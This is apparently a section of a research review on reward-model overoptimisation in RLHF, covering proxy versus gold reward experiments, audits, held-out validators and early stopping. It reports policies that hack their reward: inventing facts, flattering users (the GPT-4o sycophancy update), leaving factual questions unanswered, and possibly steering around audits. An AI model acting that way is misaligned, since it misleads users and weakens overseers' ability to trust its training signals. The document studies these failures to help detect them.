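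If this is right, a penalty and a validator are alternative ways to do the same thing, since each only selects a point on the same curve. The developer has to guess the right penalty strength before the run, whereas a validator can use evidence from the run. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and later experiments give some support to that warning.

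### Gold reward that levels off

A recent, closely controlled study by Wang and colleagues builds on this experiment. They borrow terms from economics, calling the policy a firm, the proxy its regulator, and proxy reward that isn't matched by gold reward "rent".

The experiments used policies and proxies built from three model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The prompts were divided into three non-overlapping sets: 20,000 for training reward models, 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. These two agreed on 91% of a set of test pairs. Language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 86%, so it didn't just reflect the peculiarities of one model.

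A Qwen proxy reaches higher accuracy than a Llama proxy trained on the same data, which would have confounded any comparison between families. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the Qwen proxy on less data so that both had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%. They trained Qwen and Llama policies against each proxy for 600 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.005 and three runs per combination. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 500 evaluation prompts and all the reward models scored the answers.

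Proxy reward climbed throughout, while gold reward rose and then stayed roughly level. To express how much of the climb was real, they use the index

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}},$$

with both gains in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores. By step 600 it was 0.41 and 0.43 for Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for Llama policies, so between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no gold reward behind it. They attribute the higher figures to the Llama policies' weaker start, which left less real quality within reach.

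The index also grew during training, from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600 in the first run of a Qwen policy against a Qwen proxy. The normal model in the previous section predicts a constant index, because it assumes that quality and error each make up a fixed share of any proxy gain. Its assumptions fail here too, although gold reward never collapsed. In that run, gold reward peaked at step 370, and nearly all of the proxy gain after that was error.

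Across the main runs, gold reward fell from its peak by 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations. Luck inflates the highest measured score, so even a run whose true gold reward never falls will appear to have lost something. In simulations with no real loss, using the raw maximum produced an average drop of 0.09 standard deviations, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 0.02 by smoothing the curve first. Stopping loss is also measured from the run's best checkpoint, so without smoothing, a stopping rule that lost nothing could appear to lose nearly a tenth of a standard deviation.

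### Proxies from the policy's own family

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily when both come from the same model family. In best-of-$n$ sampling, proxies overrated responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, relative to proxies from other families. This bias was present before any selection and hardly changed as $n$ grew to 256.

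Reinforcement learning also did not make a shared family detectably easier to exploit. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, the share of unbacked proxy gain differed between same-family and cross-family pairings by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. The data rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

This is mildly reassuring for a validation reward model, because a constant bonus for the policy's family raises every checkpoint's score equally and so doesn't move the peak. But the experiment varied the relationship between policy and proxy, and didn't test whether a validation model from the same family as the proxy shares more of the proxy's errors, which matters more for early stopping.

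### Spending gold reward during training

Some of the runs brought gold reward into training through random audits. An audited response received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine that grew with how much the proxy had overrated it. In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues multiplied the fine by 50 when they audited 2% of responses, by 20 at 5% and by 5 at 20%, so the expected fine stayed the same. Another set of runs audited a response whenever the main proxy scored it much higher than a proxy from another family did. Two language-model judges then compared the final policy's responses with those of the starting policy:

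| Responses audited | Fine multiplier | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 8.2%, where the two proxies disagreed | 20 | 73.1% |
| All, with no fines | – | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits clearly worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because a rare, very large penalty lets a few responses dominate an update. Auditing where the proxies disagreed was about as effective per audit as auditing at random. The disagreement-based audits were meant to cover 5% of responses, but their share rose to 8.2% because the proxies disagreed more as the policy changed.

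Disagreement between two proxies is close to what a validator measures in early stopping. In this experiment, disagreement affected the reward, so the policy could gain by avoiding it, whereas early stopping gives the policy no such incentive within a run. Slightly more responses than expected (3.7%) fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the policy was avoiding audits.

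Audits are also expensive if people have to provide the gold reward. Each run generated 307,200 responses, so auditing 5% of them would take about 15,000 human judgements, as many as some preference datasets contain.

### When gold reward falls

Other recent experiments, reported by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found much larger drops in gold reward. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. When the policy and proxy were built on Pythia 1B, an older and weaker base model, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. At high KL divergence, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

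*Rubric Dropout* shows an even clearer case than its medical run. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science rubrics reached its best gold score, 67.5%, near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. A stronger language-model judge assigned the gold scores. The test questions came from a different benchmark than the training prompts, so some of the drop may reflect poor transfer to unfamiliar questions.

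Within a single study, the gold score can fall sharply for one policy and barely fall for others. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with reward models that compare two stories and pick the better one. Every 10 steps, a gold model with 32 billion parameters rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. One policy fell from 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold model would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. Several other policies peaked within the last 40 of about 460 steps and lost almost nothing.

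Policies lost an average of 60 points from peak to final checkpoint when the reward model answered directly, and 130 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Noise inflates both figures because the peaks are raw maxima. The reasoning reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons, so that accuracy was a poor guide to which type of reward model would lead to the smaller drop.

Gold reward can peak even without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found the familiar rise and then fall. Policies with loose KL constraints did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. In these methods, the policy's probabilities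 imply a score for every response, so held-out accuracy does change from checkpoint to checkpoint. Using it to decide when to stop would take very little compute, but it had little or no relation to the policy's win rate once they accounted for model size.

### Why some runs fall and others don't

Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the KL penalty. An exploratory run with a looser penalty of 0.001 lost 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, while runs with tighter penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007. These results fit their explanation, but there were only a handful of runs and the differences were very small.

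Distance from the starting point can't be the whole explanation. The policies that levelled off finished between 112 and 261 nats away, beyond the roughly 100 nats at which gold reward peaked for Ono and colleagues. The collapsing run from Ono and colleagues also had a nominally stronger penalty, 0.01, although the coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the rewards have different scales. In the story-writing experiments, loosening the constraint raised peak gold reward. Raychev and colleagues got their best results from the weakest setting they tried.

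The quality of the proxy probably matters at least as much. In the summarisation task, ordinary training raised the Pythia 1B policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 16% to only 21%. The same procedure raised the win rate of a Qwen2.5 policy with 3 billion parameters from 36% to 90%. But on a set of general instructions, that Qwen model fell from 48% to 42%, so a better base model does not guarantee improvement.

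Policy size may also affect when gold reward peaks. With the reasoning reward models, Raychev and colleagues found that it peaked around step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters, around step 320 for one with 4 billion, and near the end of training for smaller ones. A step count tuned on a small policy could therefore be far too high for a large one. These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL divergence, not training step.

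Theory doesn't settle what to expect either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection methods such as best-of-n, in which an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery. A developer usually can't know beforehand which curve a run will follow. This is the best argument for some kind of validator, since it could guard against a decline even if most runs level off.

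### What a stop is worth

How much that insurance is worth depends on the size of the fall. Let $B_{\text{all}}$ and $L_{\text{all}}$ be the gold reward of the best and last checkpoints in a run whose reward model learned from all the comparisons. Let $B_{\text{split}}$ be the best gold reward in a run that held some comparisons out, and $\ell$ the stopping loss of that run. Holding out data beats simply training to the end when $B_{\text{split}} - \ell > L_{\text{all}}$, or equivalently when

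$$(B_{\text{all}} - B_{\text{split}}) + \ell \;<\; B_{\text{all}} - L_{\text{all}}.$$

The left side is the gold reward lost by using the safeguard, which is the loss from training with a weaker reward model plus the stopping loss. The right side is how far gold reward falls from its peak in the full-data run. If that fall is tiny, even a perfect validator can't produce a net gain in gold reward.

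The results of Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate for the flat case. Their Qwen policies trained against a Qwen proxy gained about 1.2 standard deviations of gold reward and lost 0.03 after the peak, so stopping at the peak would have increased the gain by 2% to 3%. In their best-of-n experiments at $n = 64$, the gain in gold reward was 58% of the proxy gain with 5,000 comparisons, 75% with 20,000 and 83% with 80,000. Interpolating between these figures suggests that halving the data would reduce the gold gain by about 5% to 11%, assuming that the proxy gain stays the same. Best-of-n results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but on these numbers, holding out half the data would reduce gold reward by more than stopping at the peak would increase it.

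For the science run in *Rubric Dropout*, by contrast, early stopping looks worthwhile even with a weaker reward model and an imperfect validator, because a perfect stop would have saved about 21 points. *Rubric Dropout* proposes hiding a random part of the grading rubric at each training step. Runs with this change peaked only about two points higher than the ordinary run and finished near 53%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have beaten that final score by more than 14 points, though finding the exact peak would have required the gold judge.

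In the summarisation experiment, Ono and colleagues reduced or reversed the influence of responses whose ranking would flip after a small change to the reward model. The policy finished with more gold reward than the ordinary run had at its peak. Even a perfect stopping rule for the ordinary run could not have matched this, because it can only select from the checkpoints that run produced.

A flat curve also makes a validator hard to test. Any checkpoint on the plateau has a low stopping loss, so a rule that always keeps the last checkpoint looks excellent, as does a validator that picks late checkpoints at random. Researchers who report a low stopping loss therefore need to report the last checkpoint's stopping loss as well.

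Stopping on a plateau is still useful. Ending the run at step 370 instead of 600 would have saved 38% of the training steps. Responses from Qwen policies trained against the Llama proxy also grew from 218 to 847 tokens, which makes every later use of the model more expensive.

Average gold reward can also hide serious changes in behaviour. After training against the Qwen proxy, policies invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. A Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. The share it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. The gold models score invented details much lower than honest uncertainty, but the evaluation prompts rarely included such questions, so the problem barely affected the average.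 Wang and colleagues kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so it isn't clear whether stopping at the start of the plateau would have prevented these changes.

Which checkpoint counts as best therefore depends on the evaluation prompts, for both the gold model and a validator. A narrow gold standard also affects which checkpoint counts as best. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold score had the same opening line.

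### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the full experiment of varying the share of comparisons held out, stopping each run at the validation peak and measuring the gold reward lost. Several come close. Gao and colleagues had the gold model and the held-out comparisons, but used those comparisons only to measure their reward models' loss. Bai and colleagues split their data between two reward models, but they used human preferences and had no gold model to show which checkpoint was best.

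Some researchers choose checkpoints by their score on held-out prompts, but they compute that score with the same reward they used in training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) selects chat checkpoints by their average reward on validation prompts, using the training reward model. *PragReST* (2026) does the same with a language-model judge.

Early stopping based on other signals has been tested a little. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector flags reward hacking, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to those from a run with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs based on their scores on downstream tests. It had 98% precision at identifying runs that had gone wrong, but only in a simulation of a training platform.

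Wang and colleagues came closest. During policy training, they recorded scores from the training proxy, a second proxy from another family and two gold models, which is almost everything needed to calculate a stopping loss. But all their proxies were trained on the same pool of comparisons, so both could have learned the same chance errors. Researchers could use their logs to measure how well a validator from another family works, but not what a separate sample of comparisons adds.

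The missing experiment wouldn't take an unusual amount of compute. One of their runs took 7.4 to 8.8 hours on four A100 GPUs, so testing five ways of dividing the data, with three runs each, would take roughly 450 to 530 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues used about that much for their audit runs. The experiment would need a setting where gold reward falls, such as the summarisation task with a small Pythia model, and full-data runs for comparison. Adding label errors that both reward models learn would make the test harder and more realistic.

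## Evidence from training on human preferences

Researchers who train on human preferences can rarely measure a stopping loss, because people would have to judge every checkpoint. The evidence comes from one split-data experiment, human ratings of a limited number of policies, and developers' accounts of how they checked their own models.

### Splitting human comparisons in half

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, came closest to using a held-out reward model to decide when to stop RL training. Their crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at every turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse of the two. This produced about 140,000 comparisons, or roughly 70,000 in each half after the split.

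Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and policies of the same seven sizes. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Validation reward models of all seven sizes, trained on the other half of the data, scored every policy throughout its training. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

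The training and validation scores agreed closely at first, but in every run the training reward model eventually gave higher average scores. With the largest reward models, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. If independent error had made up a constant share of the proxy gain, as in the simple normal model, the gap would have opened at the start and widened steadily. The late gap suggests that the share grew during training, much as the share of unbacked gain did in the synthetic runs by Wang and colleagues.

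Bai and colleagues also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter validation model. Larger validation models also showed bigger differences between weak and strong policies. That may be partly because a reward model that predicts preferences more confidently spreads its scores further apart, which doesn't by itself change when the score peaks during training. The results are also harder to interpret because 52-billion-parameter models wrote nearly all the responses in the preference comparisons. The small policies therefore wrote text that was unfamiliar to every reward model, and some of their runs became unstable.

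A larger reward model might also make up for the data lost in a split. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data gives a similar loss from halving the comparisons, about one point if its logarithms are natural. This loss in accuracy is small, but accuracy on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to how well a reward model holds up under optimisation.

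The experiment limited responses to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, so the policies had little room to exploit a preference for long answers. The limit elsewhere in the project was 128 tokens, which is still short by current standards. The scores diverged at 150,000 samples, but because the responses were so short, that number is unlikely to be the same for other systems.

### What the two halves had in common

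Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment isn't conclusive, because the training and validation reward models may fail in correlated ways. The gap between the two models doesn't measure the error they share, and other details in the paper suggest they shared a lot of it.

The reward models trained first on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on the crowdworkers' choices. The split applied only to the crowdworkers' choices, so both reward models could have learned the same errors from the earlier comparisons.

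The halves also came from the same people. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a random split would put each prolific worker's tastes into both halves. Putting all of a worker's comparisons in one half would turn some of those tastes into independent error, which a validator can detect. It wouldn't help with tastes that most workers share. For example, Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to check facts, and found that workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Two reward models trained on such choices would both learn to reward made-up links.

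Agreement between researchers and labellers gives a rough idea of how large this problem might be. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues, who gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, reached 77%, slightly above the 73% agreement among the researchers. Some disagreement is noise, so these figures don't measure shared error directly, but they suggest that developers can reduce shared error by working more closely with labellers, which they can't do by splitting the data differently.

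The design of the task can also cause errors, as it did at an earlier stage of Anthropic's project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Workers on the harmlessness task had always picked the more harmful response, so the reward models learned what to avoid but had few examples of a good reply to a difficult request. Policies could easily score well by refusing. Both halves of the data would have had this gap.

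Bai and colleagues diagnosed overoptimisation without a second reward model. They scored a policy's responses to held-out helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, then compared each set of scores with those of responses in the original comparison data. The harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of that range, where the reward model had few training examples, while the helpfulness scores were still well inside it. They concluded that the policy was overoptimised for harmlessness and probably underoptimised for helpfulness, and they partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts.

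In a case like this, no checkpoint is right for both tasks, and an average validation score hides the conflict. Plotting a separate validation curve for each kind of prompt would at least show whether the curves peak at different times.

### A gap is not a peak

It is tempting to read the split at 150,000 samples as the moment to stop. However, Bai and colleagues report where the two scores parted, not where human preference peaked, and people didn't rate the policies in this experiment. The following invented figures show two ways in which human preference could have developed, given exactly the same scores:

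| Training samples | Training score | Validation score | Human preference if there is no shared error | Human preference if shared error is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 150,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 250,000 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Without shared error, the last checkpoint is the best, and a developer who stopped when the scores diverged would lose 0.3 points. With large shared error, the checkpoint at 150,000 samples is the best. A developer using the safeguard would still keep the last checkpoint, because it has the highest validation score, and would lose 0.4 points.

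Stopping when the gap appears happens to be right in the second case. It would be reliable as a rule only if shared error began to outweigh real improvement at about the time independent error appeared. Both kinds of error may well grow together as the policy's responses become less familiar, but a split-data experiment can't test this without human ratings of the policies.

### Human ratings of the policies

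Bai and colleagues describe having people compare snapshots of the policy as the rigorous way to study robustness, and they did this for a later set of policies. By then they were retraining their reward models and policies about once a week on fresh comparisons. At each turn of a conversation, two snapshots each wrote a response, and a crowdworker chose which one to continue from. Bai and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to these choices to measure each snapshot's quality as judged by people.

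A reward model can also predict these ratings. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, because both scales translate into a probability of winning. The crowdworkers' choices showed that the policies improved a great deal during training, but the ratings predicted by the reward model were much too high.

Much of this discrepancy came from a difference in the conversations used, although it looks like overoptimisation. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had generated, whereas in the live test the snapshots had also written all the earlier replies. Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the actual crowdworker conversations and found that the change of conversations alone accounted for a significant part of the overestimate.

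The researchers also considered whether large score differences were misleading. If one snapshot is two points ahead of another, which is two points ahead of a third, the reward model implies that people would choose the first over the third 98% of the time. Real preferences may not add up this way. But the result hardly changed when the researchers recalculated the Elo ratings using only the reward model's choices, ignoring the size of the score differences. The remaining discrepancy was a disagreement between the reward model and the workers about the same conversations, which is much closer to the error that matters for deciding when to stop training.

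The same change of conversations would affect a validation reward model if it scored single replies to held-out prompts. If the resulting overestimate grew during training, the validation score might keep rising after human preference had started to fall. A developer building a chat system could reduce this risk by scoring whole conversations between each checkpoint and another model playing the user.

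The Elo comparison doesn't show how well a held-out reward model would have done, because the predictions came from the reward model used in training. The judges who compared snapshots also came from the same pool as the labellers, so if the labellers liked broken links, the judges presumably did too.

A validator is also likely to be least accurate around the peak, where it has to choose between good checkpoints, because better responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model ranked 74% of held-out comparisons correctly when the responses came mostly from the earliest model, 70% when they were chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from the latest policies.

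Including newer comparisons seems to produce a better policy. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies using datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only responses from the earliest model, and the other also included responses from best-of-n sampling and from trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The test concerned the reward model used for training, but a validation reward model probably needs recent responses too.

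Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI report the clearest peak in human-rated quality. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting point than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, human preference fell although the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. This is worse than the near-random scoring in the synthetic runs by Ono and colleagues, because an anti-correlated score systematically favours the poorer summaries.

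This is good evidence that human preference can decline under optimisation, but weaker evidence about when to stop a run. Each policy came from a separate run with its own KL penalty. Treating the policies as successive checkpoints relies on the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, which may not hold in every setup. The reward model was also an earlier version than those used for the paper's main results. Scoring the same policies with a second reward model, trained on comparisons not used to train the first, would have directly tested whether a validator's score peaks where human preference does.

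Stiennon and colleagues showed that a metric can stop predicting human preferences without being exploited. ROUGE, an older automatic metric, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50% when the summaries came from policies trained on human feedback. Those policies were trained against a reward model rather than ROUGE, but their summaries had changed in ways ROUGE couldn't measure. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of these comparisons.

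As with ROUGE, the policy doesn't train against the validator, but the policy's responses can still move beyond what the validator can score reliably.

Their tests also found an error that a new sample of labels probably wouldn't fix. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people judged the results. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model used for policy training, with 6.7 billion parameters, ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model evidently gave length more weight than people did. It may have learned to use length as a rough sign of quality, because longer summaries tend to include more of the post. A second model of the same design, trained on the other half of the data, would probably learn the same shortcut.

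### Checks before release

When Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models, it also scored them with a second, more general reward model, trained on open-source preference datasets, to guard against Goodhart's law. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions, with new human comparisons and updated reward models along the way. The developers mostly used their latest reward models to choose among candidates within each round, and had people evaluate the major versions later. They observed no divergence from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it.

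Meta gives no figures for this check, and the second reward model's training data wasn't separate from that of the main reward models, which had trained on more than a million of Meta's own comparisons mixed with open-source ones. Errors shared by the reward models could therefore have kept their scores from diverging. The policies may also not have been overoptimised. A run without the updates would have tested Meta's explanation, and a deliberately overoptimised policy would have shown whether the second reward model could detect overoptimisation.

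Other checks did find differences. Llama 2's win rate against ChatGPT was higher when Meta's own reward models judged the responses than when GPT-4 did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. The developers also noticed, from reading responses, that the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poetry, even though the models were improving overall. They fixed this by adding some of the best responses from earlier versions to the training examples. Such a loss is easy to miss in an average score, because rhyming poetry makes up a small part of most prompt sets.

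*Llama 2* also mentions early stopping, after 200 to 400 iterations of PPO. The developers decided when to stop by running evaluations on held-out prompts, but they don't specify what scored the responses. If it was the training reward model, the evaluations tested only whether the gains carried over to new prompts. Their labelling process provided a more useful check. It used responses from both the new version and the previous one, so the labels they needed for the next reward model also showed which version people preferred.

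Human feedback can have the same fault that a developer is trying to detect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

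OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

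Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

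Although the A/B test involved real users having new conversations, it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If people tend to reward agreement in the moment, this affects both the training and the test. A reward model trained on a held-out half of the ratings would very likely have scored the sycophantic model highly too. One trained only on the data behind the primary signal might not have, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

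The case is weaker evidence about when to stop training. The mix of rewards seems to have been at fault, so the model may have become more sycophantic from the beginning of training, and an earlier checkpoint might have had the same problem to a lesser degree. We also can't infer from this case how often such checks fail, because companies are much more likely to explain a failure that millions of users noticed than an update that went well or one whose faults nobody spotted. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committing to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

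A more recent recipe from Amazon uses held-out prompts without a held-out reward model. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages and put RLHF last, partly to limit how long the policy trained against a reward it could exploit. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from the dataset Bai and colleagues published, but the training didn't use its human labels.

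Every five steps, Chang and colleagues scored the policy's responses to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. They say they used the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward, so this check couldn't reveal that model's errors. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 but give no rule for choosing it in their account of this stage.

They have better evidence that the stage as a whole helped. A different language model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared the policy's responses with those of an early version of GPT-4. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests they monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. The win rates come from the same benchmark as the Arena-Hard prompts, so they may be slightly too high if the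 score on those prompts influenced the choice of checkpoint. But choosing among a few dozen iterations can't explain gains of this size.

Trials with other prompts show why those extra tests were useful. With one alternative set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Training on an unfiltered version of the final prompt set made coding and instruction following worse. A program can check the answers or requirements in many tests of these skills, so those tests don't depend on the reward model's judgement.

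The published win rates cover only the start of the RLHF stage and iteration 29. Quality might have peaked at iteration 15, or it might still have been rising when training stopped. If Chang and colleagues saved the other checkpoints, they could have the same judge compare them to find out, without another training run.

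## Validators from other model families and language-model judges

Chang and colleagues trained their policy against one company's reward model and had another company's language model judge the result. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, although they seem to provide a stronger check than two reward models trained on halves of one dataset. Two scoring models can share errors because they were trained on the same comparisons, started from the same pretrained language model, or follow the same written judging instructions. Experiments have varied each of these factors, though rarely one at a time.

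### Changing only the random seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of random seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. Fine-tuning each copy five times on the same data, changing only the fine-tuning seed, gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

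The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on the two tasks with human preference data (summarising Reddit posts and answering in a helpful dialogue). Their scores differed much more on responses chosen because one of the models scored them highly. In the test below, one of the largest reward models picked the best of $n$ summaries, and the others scored its choice. The figures are average gains over a single random summary.

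| $n$ | Reward model that chose | Others with the same pretraining seed | Others with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Reward models with the same pretraining seed confirmed about 89% of the gain, and those with a different one confirmed about 76%. These shares hardly changed as $n$ grew, which fits the normal model. Under that model, changing the pretraining seed roughly doubled the independent error that a validator could detect, from 11% of the proxy gain to 24%. At $n = 64$, validators with a different pretraining seed detected an error of 20% for the smallest reward models and 26% for the middle size, so larger reward models didn't solve the problem.

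All 25 reward models learned from the same comparisons, so these figures leave out errors caused by chance in that sample. Bai and colleagues trained their two reward models on separate comparisons, but both started from language models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues' experiment may therefore have understated overoptimisation.

They also trained policies against the average score of five reward models. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons, supplied the gold scores. These are the results for helpful dialogue with the smallest reward models:

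| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Using different pretraining seeds delayed the decline and made it milder, but didn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, only the policies trained against a single reward model declined, and only slightly.

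The gold scores may be too high for all of these policies, because the gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models, and found more overoptimisation. This suggests that a validator trained on the same comparisons underestimates the decline, although PaLM 2 also belonged to a different model family, which may explain some of the difference.

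Every reward model scored some behaviours too highly. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for their average. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparisons, so the labellers' taste doesn't obviously explain the reward models' preference for lists. That preference probably came from the way the models generalise, so a fresh sample of similar comparisons might well have produced it again. As Eisenstein and colleagues explain, ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data. Further away, where optimisation can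 take a policy, the ensemble's members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How much disagreement reveals

A year earlier, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models shows where they are wrong. They used the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained an oracle reward model on all of these comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as correct. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model, but each had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

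Disagreement within the ensemble correlated only weakly with its error, at 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, so it explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on its own half of the data, rather than all of it, raised the correlation slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues later found.

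A training reward model and a validation reward model are in effect an ensemble of two. But the validator's task is easier than the ensemble's was, because it only has to rank checkpoints by their average score over hundreds of prompts, not identify individual mistakes. Averaging cancels scattered errors but not systematic ones, such as overrating lists. The experiment also didn't optimise a policy against the reward models, so it can't show whether their disagreement becomes more informative as a policy starts to exploit one of them.

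### A panel of judges from other families

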